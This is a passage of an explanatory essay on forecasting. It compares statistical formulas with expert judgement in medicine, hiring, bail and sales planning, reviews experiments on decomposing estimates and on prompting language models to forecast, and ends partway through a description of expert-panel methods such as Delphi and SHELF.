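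Some of these averages are fragile. The near-tie in the last row depends on one study of 38 students, in which staff ratings reached 0.74 and the formula 0.54. Without it, the experts' average would be about 0.38. But when Kuncel and colleagues used their strictest correction for formulas that fit their own sample too well, the formula's lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though the experts did not move ahead. The lead on job performance is based on the most samples, and several of the formulas there averaged the scores with equal weights.

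### Why doctors hold their own at diagnosis

Medicine is the main exception. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015), found 31 studies that compared doctors' judgements with a published rule on the same patients, for conditions such as blood clots, broken ankles and appendicitis. They counted missed cases, in which a patient with the disease is classified as free of it, separately from false alarms, in which a healthy patient is classified as ill and may then have an unnecessary scan or treatment. The results of their 46 comparisons follow.

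| Result | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Rule better on one kind of error and no worse on the other | 9 |
| About the same on both | 17 |
| Rule worse on one or both, and better on neither | 16 |
| Rule better on one and worse on the other | 4 |

In five of the 46, the doctors could also see the rule's result. The rule never did better on both kinds of error at once.

Sanders and colleagues think many of the differences between doctors and rules come from the cut-off each uses. Suppose 1,000 patients have chest pain and 100 of them have a clot in the lung. Doctors send 500 home without a scan, including 5 with a clot. A rule would send 600 home, including 12 with a clot. The rule would spare 100 more people a scan but miss 7 more clots. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a missed clot is compared with a needless scan. A stricter cut-off for sending patients home might make the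 rule's results identical to the doctors'. Most of the older studies report a single correlation or accuracy figure, which doesn't show this trade-off.

The studies have weaknesses that could bias the comparison in either direction. Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 to have a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. In many, researchers worked out the rule's answer afterwards and may already have known the diagnosis, which would make the rule look more accurate than it is. In some of the throat and ankle studies, doctors probably knew that every patient would have the test whatever they decided, so they could call a patient healthy at no risk. Their accuracy in these studies may therefore differ from their accuracy in ordinary practice.

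The doctors also had more information, because they had examined the patients, whereas a rule uses only a few recorded items. This difference breaks Meehl's first ground rule, and Dawes and colleagues noticed that the medical studies in which clinicians did better tended to break it in the same way. In one, a specialist who had examined the patients in intensive care predicted their outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. A later version, APACHE-III, predicted survival better than doctors did.

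Extra information cannot be the whole explanation, because parole interviewers and hiring experts also had it and still predicted less accurately than the formulas. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the data included an interview. Pressing on an ankle probably gives a doctor a more valid cue than half an hour of conversation gives an employer. The doctor also finds out from the X-ray within the hour whether the ankle was broken, while the parole interviewer may never hear what became of the prisoner. Emergency medicine therefore comes closer than hiring to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition.

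The rules may also include the doctor's judgement. The Wells score for a clot in the lung, which Sanders and colleagues compared with clinical judgement more often than any other rule for that condition, gives points if the doctor thinks a clot is the most likely diagnosis. This limits how far the score can differ from the doctor's opinion.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best argument for letting experts overrule a formula. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, based on his age, subject and personality. Then the professor's doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would drop the 90% estimate. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that the data used to build it may not have included one.

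The example works because the fact is certain, it nearly settles the outcome, and no analyst could have estimated a weight for it. Most facts that make people want to overrule a formula are less clear-cut. Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no forecasts about 100 drugs and gets 80 right. Each time the drug forecaster reverses a forecast, she either corrects a mistake or creates one, so she improves on the formula's score only if more than half of the forecasts she reverses were wrong.

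Broken legs only: she reverses 5, of which 4 were wrong: 80 + 4 − 1 = 83

Anything suspicious: she reverses 20, of which 7 were wrong: 80 + 7 − 13 = 74

In the second case she has some skill, since the formula is wrong in 35% of the predictions she overrules, compared with 20% overall. Her changes still do harm, because her evidence justifies doubting the formula's answer more, but not reversing it. If she gave probabilities instead, she could lower her confidence in that answer from, say, 80% to 65%, and lose less when she is wrong.

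In laboratory studies, people behaved like the second forecaster. Dawes and colleagues describe an experiment in which Goldberg gave experts a simple rule for telling psychosis from neurosis, which was right about 70% of the time. The experts were free to improve on the rule, but did worse than it. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen ran a similar test in which people had to pick the winner of baseball's most valuable player award from a list of candidates. They were told, correctly, that the candidate whose team finished highest had won 70% of the time. Both those who knew a lot about baseball and those who knew little did worse than the rule, and the more knowledgeable group did worst, apparently because they used the rule less. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had tried this in only a few settings.

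Dawes looked in his own department for cases that would justify overruling a formula. The University of Oregon's psychologists had a formula that would have rejected 55% of applicants for graduate study without rejecting anyone the admissions committee had accepted. The following year he told his colleagues that he was using it to screen applications, but he secretly passed on any rejected applicant who seemed to have a special strength that grades and test scores did not show. His colleagues did not notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each of them, there was someone above the cut-off with a comparable strength and better scores. This shows that the exceptions would not have changed the committee's choices, but not that those applicants would have done badly.

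### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Field data are more convincing, because the people involved do the job for a living and can act on anything they notice. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Of the workers who left, half did so within 99 days, although their first weeks were paid training. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could ignore it.

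Hoffman and colleagues estimate that the test lengthened the average time hires stayed in the job by about a quarter. For 445 managers, they then counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made.

Managers who made more exceptions had recruits who left sooner. If they had made exceptions only for broken legs, meaning decisive facts that the test missed, their recruits should have stayed longer. When the exception rate was one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) higher, recruits stayed 6% to 7% less time, even compared with recruits of other managers at the same site. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 26% at sites with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at sites one standard deviation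 above it.

Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases in which green applicants had turned the job down. To get round this, they compared applicants who were passed over one month but hired later with the lower-rated applicants hired ahead of them. Greens and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% to 14% longer than the red. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, but that estimate is too noisy to rely on. Managers also did not seem to be giving up length of stay to get faster workers. At the firms that measured output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people.

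The study compares managers who make many exceptions with managers who make few. It does not report what share of managers would have done better by following the test, and some may have made good exceptions. The managers usually did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues warn that discretion may be more valuable in skilled jobs.

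### Judges who overrule a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated that share for judges who decide whether to jail defendants before trial. They studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. A points system based on facts such as age and criminal record recommended release in about 84% of cases and detention in the rest. Judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, which was 18% of all recommendations.

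A judge may overrule the score simply because she is more lenient than the people who set the cut-off, which does not make her a worse predictor. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the score at her own rate of release. If she released 83% of defendants, they compared her decisions with releasing the 83% with the lowest scores. They evaluated both by how many of those released were arrested again or failed to appear in court.

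The researchers faced the same difficulty as the parole study, since nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved. But the rota assigned judges to cases more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone with a score below a given level, so their cases show roughly how that whole group behaves, and the researchers extrapolated from them. Without this extrapolation, the share of judges who did worse than the score could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

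Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the score and 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to overrule. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 also reports that 90% of judges did worse.

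The successful 10% of judges overruled the score about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked much the same on paper. They had similar experience and politics, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have differed in their use of facts outside the score. In a survey, they attached more importance than the weaker judges to mental health, drug use and money, and less to demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk people in other cases, with no detectable effect on misconduct. Formulas that predicted each group's own decisions did better than the weaker judges but worse than the stronger ones, so only the stronger judges' departures from their usual practice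 carried useful information.

This supports Meehl's argument but also limits it. There were facts outside the formula worth acting on, but only about six of the 62 judges could tell them from distractions. A court could not give discretion to those six alone, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them. The judges also had little opportunity to discover such useful facts. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked questions during it.

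People may do better when the formula has made a definite mistake. Chouldechova and co-authors (2022) studied a hotline for reports of child maltreatment where a computer tool, because of a technical fault, had shown staff the wrong risk score for some families. Staff were less likely to follow the tool in those cases, although nobody had told them which scores were wrong. They had taken the calls and could see other information about the families. A score that contradicts everything else on the screen resembles the broken-leg case, and is easier to recognise than a defendant who is slightly riskier than his record suggests.

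Decisions to overrule a formula also depend on more than disagreement about risk. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that decisions changed even where the prediction of risk did not. Albright suggests this is because judges who follow the recommendation have less to fear if the defendant commits a crime. Some judges may therefore follow or reject a formula with little thought about whether it is right.

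### Planners who adjust sales forecasts

Companies that forecast demand for thousands of products usually have a computer produce the first forecast and let a planner change it. For a 2009 study, Robert Fildes and colleagues collected more than 60,000 such forecasts and their outcomes from four companies. In three of the four, the planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average, a much better record than the judges' or the hiring managers'.

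The improvement came mostly from large adjustments, and small ones often made the forecast worse. A planner who halves a forecast probably knows something specific, such as that a supermarket is about to drop the product, while one who trims it by 3% may only be reacting to last month's figures or showing that he has looked at it. Downward adjustments also helped much more often than upward ones, and planners who adjusted upwards were more often wrong about the direction. Fildes and colleagues attribute this to optimism. OTexts describes another motive that would look the same in the data, which is that a manager may raise the forecast because running out of stock costs more than having some left over. That can be a sensible way to decide how much to order, but it produces a bad forecast, and the textbook advises keeping the forecast separate from the ordering decision.

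Planners have two advantages over the judges: many of their facts are real, dated events that the computer has no record of, and they can learn within weeks what sold. Dawes and colleagues mention a business study by Blattberg and Hoch in which managers also had inside information. Blattberg and Hoch recommended giving the model and the manager equal weight. Averaging uses what the manager knows without letting him discard the model, but it would be wrong in a genuine broken-leg case, where the model should get no weight.

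### Forecasts with no earlier cases

All of these comparisons need cues expressed as numbers and recorded outcomes, usually for hundreds or thousands of similar cases. The drug forecaster has both, since regulators have ruled on a great many applications. The record of the judges and hiring managers gives her a reason to be cautious about overruling a formula fitted to those rulings.

The finding that 90% of judges did worse than a formula is a much weaker guide for someone forecasting whether a new kind of treaty will survive until 2045. She has no formula fitted to past treaties of that kind, only a chain of probabilities that she has judged herself and nobody has tested. If she overrules it, she is preferring one untested judgement to another, as forecasters do when they adjust their own models of when advanced AI will arrive. Her model probably leaves out more than a bail score does,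 so there should be more "broken legs" (decisive facts the model omits) for her to find. But, as with any long-range forecast, she has had no practice at recognising them, so she can't use the finding about judges to decide how often to depart from her own model.

Choosing only questions with coded cues could also bias the comparison against experts, whose advantage may lie in what nobody has coded. Dawes and colleagues reply that an expert can score even an overall impression, such as how much she liked an interviewee, and an analyst can then test whether the score predicts anything. This is good advice, but it only helps where outcome data are available.

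### Why people reject formulas that work

Experts and their clients have rarely welcomed these findings. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout describe a formula that predicted the auction prices of mature Bordeaux wines better than expert tasters did. It accounted for 83% of the variation in price. A journalist described the wine trade's reaction as "somewhere between violent and hysterical".

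Meehl thought that some of the resistance to formulas came from ignorance, from people's vanity about their own judgement and from fear for their professional status. Dawes and colleagues also attribute it to hindsight. After something has happened, people can nearly always find earlier facts that seem to explain it, so they come to believe that they understand how lives turn out. They don't notice how often the same facts led to something else. A formula with a correlation of 0.3 then seems weak compared with what they think they understand, though neither can predict much.

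A more reasonable worry is that a formula may become outdated as the world changes. Kuncel and colleagues reply that the main dimensions of job performance have stayed much the same for decades and that, as Dawes found, the exact weights matter little. Dawes and colleagues point out that an analyst can refit a formula as outcomes arrive, while few clinicians keep systematic records of how their own predictions turned out. Both replies depend on gradual change and regular data on outcomes, so neither helps much in the first months after a sudden change, when a person who has read the news knows something that isn't yet in the data.

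Seeing a formula make mistakes also puts people off it. In experiments published in 2015 by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, people chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, often their own. Those who had first seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made similar mistakes. Even a good model of an uncertain outcome will often be wrong, so showing people its record may make them trust it less.

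In later experiments, published in 2018, the same researchers let some people adjust the model's forecasts. These people were considerably more willing to use the model, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result. Those who could move a forecast by only a few points were about as willing as those with more freedom, so people seem to have wanted some say in the result, however small.

An organisation could therefore win acceptance for a model by allowing small adjustments, with a small loss of accuracy. But small adjustments did harm in the companies Fildes studied, and a tight limit would rule out the large ones that helped. For example, a planner who learned that a supermarket was dropping the product could take only 3% off the forecast. The organisation would need to make an exception for large changes, and it could ask the planner to name the fact behind each one, so that someone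 could later count how many of those facts were true.

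## Experiments that ask people to decompose or explain a judgement

If no formula has been fitted to outcomes, an expert who wants an explicit model has to break her own judgement into parts. To test whether this improves the judgement, psychologists have asked one group for an answer directly and another group for the parts, or the reasons, first. The second group did far better on some tasks and clearly worse on others.

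### Estimating a quantity from its parts

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 business students questions such as how many pupils dropped out of American high schools in 1969. About half answered directly. The others estimated the country's population, the percentage in education, the percentage of those in high school, and the percentage of high-school pupils who dropped out. Their answer was the product of these four estimates.

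The researchers scored each answer by its error ratio, calculated by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. A perfect answer scores 1, and an answer ten times too high or too low scores 10. When people estimated the weight of tobacco grown in the United States, 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the decomposed ones. Decomposition made almost no difference to estimates of the number of American families, which people roughly knew.

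The researchers had written the breakdowns themselves. In a side test, 11 people who devised their own breakdowns did worse on both problems than 11 who received ready-made ones. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it would matter to forecasters, who usually have to write their own.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, reanalysed data from a similar 1988 study by MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic, separating the large, unfamiliar quantities from the rest. For six of these, such as the number of cigarettes smoked, decomposition reduced the typical error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0. For five smaller quantities on which people largely agreed, such as the number of doctors, it raised the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3.

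They then ran a new experiment with 280 people and ten quantities, and assigned people at random to the direct or the decomposed version. Between 30 and 65 people answered each version of each question.

| Quantity | Correct answer | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
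| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures in 1933 or 1993 (the article's wording gives 1993) | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.33 | 1.86 |
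| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.71 | 6.92 |

The date of the bank failures is probably a misprint, since about 4,000 American banks failed in 1933 and only a few dozen sixty years later. An earlier misprint shows why MacGregor and Armstrong expected decomposition to help with large numbers. The 1975 article gave the number of postcards sent to a Philadelphia radio contest as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million. Other researchers cited the wrong number without noticing the error, because few people have an intuitive sense of numbers that large.

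Decomposition helped with five of the six large quantities, though for shoes and trousers the gain could be due to chance. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical improvement as about 20-fold, but they subtracted one error ratio from the other. Dividing them, which is what "fold" usually means, gives about fourfold. Decomposition also did more to remove absurd answers than to produce good ones. Across all ten quantities, 10.9% of the direct estimates were within 10% of the truth, compared with 9.0% of the decomposed ones.

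### How errors in the parts combine

Suppose an estimate is the product of four parts, and each part is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5.

All four too high: 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 5.1

Two too high and two too low: (1.5 × 1.5) ÷ (1.5 × 1.5) = 1

Independent errors, typical result: 1.5^√4 = 2.25

The square root appears because independent errors sometimes offset each other, so the total error grows more slowly than the number of parts. It still grows, so the product is typically less accurate than any one of its parts, and decomposition helps only if the parts are much easier to judge than the whole. If a direct guess would be wrong by a factor of 30, decomposing the question improves the estimate even when all four errors are in the same direction. But it will usually make the estimate worse if the direct guess would be wrong by a factor of only 1.2, as people's guesses about the number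 of presidents were.

When people add estimates, independent errors partly cancel. Suppose a manager forecasts sales of 100 in each of four regions, and each forecast is typically wrong by 20. If the errors are independent, the total of 400 will typically be wrong by about 40, which is 10%, half the percentage error of each region. If the manager is 20% too optimistic in every region, the total is also 20% too high. Multiplying makes a shared error larger, so two parts that are each 20% too high give an answer 44% too high. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a handbook chapter, warns that multiplying is especially sensitive to errors that the parts have in common.

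In the question about Argentine immigrants, the parts were no easier to estimate than the whole, and people disagreed about each part as much as about the answer. The breakdown also introduced the kind of extreme number that decomposition is supposed to avoid. It began with the population of the United States, so people had to multiply by roughly a thousandth of one per cent to get an answer near 2,800.

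Most forecasts are probabilities, and none of these experiments tested those. The drug forecaster's 30% cannot be too low by more than a factor of 3.3, because no probability exceeds 100%, so she has no hundredfold error to remove. Her question is more like those about familiar quantities, where breaking down the estimate helped little or did some harm. Decomposition might help more with very small probabilities. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to have as much trouble with tiny numbers as with huge ones, but they did not test tiny ones.

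Splitting up a probability also brings a problem of its own, which is that the answer depends on how many parts someone thinks of. The forecaster Molly Hickman, in *How Not To Predict The Future*, describes forecasting whether Xi Jinping would still lead the Chinese Communist Party at the end of 2022. She listed ways he might lose the post, gave each a small probability and worked out the chance that none would happen. This gave 72%, when the average forecaster on the same platform said 94%. Xi kept the post. Ten events with a 3% chance each produce a similar figure:

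0.97^10 ≈ 0.74

If the chances are really 1.5% each, the answer is 86%, and hardly anyone can tell a 3% chance from a 1.5% one by intuition. Leaving parts out causes the opposite mistake. In a 1978 study, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers removed several main branches, people moved far too little of those branches' probability to "all other problems".

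Hickman also used two different chains to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, and got 16.1% from one and 1.7% from the other. A single direct estimate would have hidden this inconsistency, so the second chain was useful even though she still couldn't tell which number to believe. She recommends trying several decompositions, averaging their results with more weight on the ones that make most sense, and then considering any remaining feeling that the answer is wrong.

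### Separate ratings before an overall impression

Kahneman found an early way to combine the two in the Israeli army in the mid-1950s, as he describes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Interviewers had been talking to recruits for 15 to 20 minutes and forming a general impression of how well each would do, but these impressions had proved almost useless. Kahneman, then a 21-year-old lieutenant, chose six traits, such as responsibility and sociability, and wrote factual questions for each about matters like past jobs and punctuality. Interviewers had to score one trait from 1 to 5 before moving on to the next, so that a good first impression would not influence the other scores.

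The interviewers hated it, and one complained that Kahneman was turning them into robots. As a compromise, he told them to finish the six ratings, then close their eyes, imagine the recruit as a soldier and give an overall score. Some months later, the army compared several hundred interviews with commanders' assessments. The sum of the six ratings predicted performance much better than the old impressions had. To Kahneman's surprise, the eyes-closed score did just as well as the sum, and the army gave it equal weight in the final mark.

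The new interview was compared with the old one without random assignment, and the book gives no correlations. Kahneman changed the questions, the order and the scoring together, so nobody can say how much the delay contributed. Later evidence supports the general advantage of structure. In a 2022 review of hiring methods, Sackett and colleagues estimated a correlation with job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. There is much less evidence that an overall impression becomes useful once the separate ratings are finished.

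### Training forecasters in probability

A much better experiment comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that competed in the US intelligence community's forecasting tournaments. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how 1,593 volunteers were randomly assigned to nine groups in the first year. A third of the groups received no training. Another third had about 45 minutes of scenario training, which taught them to imagine more possible futures, use decision trees and keep their probabilities consistent. The rest had equally long probability training, which taught them to look up how often similar events had happened, average the estimates of models, polls and experts, and watch for overconfidence.

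The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better, for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of the time each question was open. The team used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so its figures are double those on the usual scale.

| How people worked | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Alone, but shown others' forecasts | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
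| In teams | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Over the whole year, probability training beat scenario training, which beat no training. Probability training helped again in the second year, with 943 volunteers and new questions. Trained forecasters were still more accurate after Mellers and colleagues allowed for how often people updated their forecasts and for how late they made them, when more was known.

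Each course combined several pieces of advice, so the experiment can't show which piece worked. Still, the course with decision trees, the closer of the two to decomposition, helped less than the one that told people to look up past frequencies. For the drug forecaster, this suggests that finding the approval rate for similar drugs is a better use of 45 minutes than drawing a more detailed tree.

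### When giving reasons makes a judgement worse

Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler published the best-known evidence that explaining a judgement can make it worse in 1991. They asked 49 students to taste five strawberry jams that expert tasters for a consumer magazine had ranked from 1st to 44th. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55. The average correlation was 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Wilson and Schooler think that people focus on reasons that are easy to put into words, such as chunkiness, and then change their opinion to match those reasons.

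In a second study, 243 students chose among university courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated how much every fact about every course mattered to them. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. The second group's task resembled that of the army interviewers, but nobody added up the ratings, so the students still had to combine everything in their heads and had more to combine.

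A student who disagrees with an expert about jam is not clearly mistaken, so a task with a right answer makes a better test. In 1999, Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine asked self-described basketball experts to predict games in the last-16 round of a national college tournament. Those who first analysed their reasons picked fewer winners. But that round has only eight games, no matter how many people predict them, so one or two upsets that happened to favour gut feeling could have produced much of the difference.

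Other studies suggest that the harm depends on the task. In 2000 McMackin and Slovic found that giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like advertisements, but better at estimating facts such as the length of the Amazon. In 2011 Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants and found that merely thinking aloud did not change people's performance, while having to describe or explain their thinking improved it on average. Many of those tasks were puzzles and problems with a method to find. Forecasting a drug approval is probably more like estimating the length of the Amazon than tasting jam, since most of the evidence is already in words and numbers.

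Schooler had earlier reported a similar effect on memory, which psychologists call verbal overshadowing. In his 1990 experiment with Tonya Engstler-Schooler, people watched a video of a bank robbery. Twenty minutes later, some spent five minutes describing the robber's face, and the others did an unrelated task. Then 38% of those who had described him picked him out of a line-up of eight photographs, compared with 64% of the others.

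In 2014 dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment from an agreed plan. In 22 laboratories that kept the original timing, describing the face lowered correct identifications by 16 percentage points. In 31 laboratories where people described the face straight after the video and waited before the line-up, the drop was only 4 points. So the effect is real, but it is smaller than first reported and depends on timing. Because the robber was in every line-up, the results don't show whether describing him harmed people's memory of his face or only made them more reluctant to pick anyone.

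Neither the jam finding nor the basketball finding has been tested on that scale. These studies are weak evidence that explaining her judgement will make the drug forecaster less accurate. They are still a reason for her to write down her overall probability before she starts explaining it, so that she can later score her estimates from before and after.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have long taught Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a method Richards Heuer of the CIA developed in the 1970s, which is meant to stop analysts from favouring their first idea. The analyst lists every plausible hypothesis across the top of a table and every piece of evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece is consistent with each hypothesis. She favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most evidence for it.

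Agencies adopted ACH long before anyone tested it properly. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, Paul Lehner and colleagues found that it reduced bias towards an initial hypothesis only among those with no experience of intelligence work. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested its accuracy in 2018 with 50 intelligence analysts, some of whom had just been trained in ACH. The analysts judged the probability that a person belonged to each of several groups, using evidence from which the researchers could calculate the right answers. Those who used ACH were better at assessing which information was useful. But their probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of analysts who used no particular method, and less likely to add up properly.

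The sample was small, so ACH may do no harm. But it has no rule for turning the finished table into a probability. Analysts have to do that in their heads, and counting the marks against each hypothesis gives a decisive fact the same weight as a trivial one. Mandel and colleagues improved accuracy far more with simple arithmetic. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%.

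### Telling language models to work in steps

Researchers can test instructions on a language model much more cheaply than on people. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four models from 2024 the same 100 yes-or-no questions with 38 prompts. One prompt was a plain request for a probability, and each of the others added an instruction. The models could not search for news.

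Most instructions made no clear difference. Brier scores were slightly worse when the models were told to break the event into parts (by 0.007) or to make a rough calculation from simpler quantities (by 0.008), but these differences could be chance. Asking the models first how often similar events had happened improved the score by 0.011, but this was statistically significant only in the simpler of two planned analyses. Telling them to use Bayesian reasoning, which means starting from a prior probability and revising it for each piece of evidence, made the score worse by 0.030. It also pushed forecasts further from 50%, to an average distance of 20 percentage points instead of 13, so the models apparently became more confident without gaining any information.

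A second study tried longer prompts and added two models trained to reason before answering. Only one prompt, written by an expert human forecaster, had a significant effect, and it made the score worse by 0.023. That prompt asked for the odds of the event, then for new odds assuming each of two or three related statements was true, then for a final answer.

In all these tests the model still chose the final number itself. Several systems from 2026 have the model supply the parts and leave the combining to a formula. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, had models calculate a base probability from a standard quantitative model, then list facts outside that model and give each a multiplier. The multipliers apply to the odds, which are the probability of the event divided by the probability that it does not happen. For the drug forecaster, a 60% base rate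 is odds of 1.5. If a strong trial multiplies them by 1.5 and a safety warning by 0.8:

1.5 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.8, and 1.8 ÷ (1 + 1.8) ≈ 64%

Cao and colleagues compared this with a model that searched the web and reasoned in prose. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the structured version improved the Brier score from 0.134 to 0.123 on questions from the betting site Polymarket, and from 0.103 to 0.087 on questions from Kalshi, another betting site. It also beat the forecasts implied by betting prices, which scored 0.149 on Polymarket and 0.106 on Kalshi. On Polymarket, the gains were much larger for share and cryptocurrency prices, where a textbook formula gives a good base probability, than for sport, where the score barely changed.

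The structured version also searched differently, so the arithmetic may not account for all of the improvement. When Cao and colleagues kept everything else the same and let the model combine the factors in prose, the score rose from 0.076 to 0.082, but that test covered only 37 events. Having the factors written down did let them look for mistakes. On questions about share prices, a second model later rated 73% of the adjustments as being in the right direction, and rated factors as overstated far more often than understated. The second model had access to the outcomes, so hindsight may have affected its ratings.

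In *LEAP*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of combining the same evidence. In one, a model read all the evidence and answered. In the other, it was shown each item alone and rated how strongly that item supported each outcome, and a formula combined these ratings with a prior. The formula gave more accurate answers with all five models tested, and better Brier scores with three. Some of the questions were about facts that a search could find, so this was only partly a test of forecasting.

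Shared errors were a problem here too, because several articles may repeat one report. A formula that treats the articles as independent will count that report several times. If the drug's safety warning appears in two articles and the forecaster multiplies the odds by 0.8 twice instead of once, her estimate drops from 64% to 59% although she has learned nothing new. Chen and colleagues had the model label the source of each item and kept one item per source. Without this step, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy rose from 0.088 to 0.158.

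Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, got the opposite result. In his system, a language model searches for evidence in up to ten steps. After each step it rewrites a short summary of the evidence for and against the event, with its current probability. Murphy replayed the same evidence for 80 questions through an explicit version of Bayes' rule. A model rated from 0 to 10 how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen, and again if it were not, and the ratio of the two ratings was used to update the odds. The best explicit version had a Brier score of about 0.117, against 0.088 for the model's own updating (lower is better). Ignoring the evidence would have scored 0.136.

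Murphy had even tuned the explicit version on the same 80 questions, which should have inflated its score. It did best when each piece of evidence received only about a third of the weight that Bayes' rule would give it, probably because the search results overlapped. The written summary was more useful than the formula. It improved the forecasts of two of the three models he tested but had no clear effect on GPT-5.4's. Chen and colleagues compared their formula with a weaker baseline, a model that read all the evidence in one pass and kept no notes.

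## Structured elicitation from panels of experts

When nobody has measured a quantity, an organisation can ask several experts to estimate it and combine their answers. For the drug forecast, it might ask six people who know the industry how many months the firm will take to file its application. Each gives a range, and an analyst enters the combined range into the forecasting model.

Many organisations gather expert judgement informally, around a table, where one confident or senior person can pull everyone else's answer towards their own. Structured protocols are meant to prevent this. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) compares three, all of which have experts give their first answers privately. Current advice for all three is to use four to ten experts. Choosing the most eminent people does not seem to help, since research cited by Hanea and colleagues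 found no correlation between credentials or peers' recommendations and the quality of people's judgements about uncertain facts. They advise recruiting people who differ in age, experience and specialism.

### Four ways to run a panel

Delphi is the oldest of the four main protocols. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it in the 1950s. In the classic version the experts never meet. A coordinator sends each of them a questionnaire, then sends back a summary of the answers, often with anonymous reasons from the experts whose answers were furthest from the middle. The experts then answer again, and the process repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. The median of the last round usually becomes the panel's answer.

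Suppose the six experts estimate 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 and 20 months, and the last one explains that the firm has to repeat a factory inspection. The panel has learned from her if the others raise their estimates, but it has lost its most useful information if she drops to 10 because nobody agrees with her. Anonymity protects her from pressure by a senior colleague, but she may still feel pressure to move towards the median.

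In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), the experts meet and try to agree.

1. They read a summary of the evidence and practise stating uncertainty as numbers.
2. Each privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, then a median, then the values that divide each half into two equally likely parts.
3. A facilitator fits a curve to each person's answers and shows all the curves together.
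4. The experts discuss why the curves differ.
5. They agree on one distribution, which should describe what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.
6. The facilitator tells them what it implies, such as a 10% chance that filing takes more than 15 months, and they adjust it if that seems wrong.

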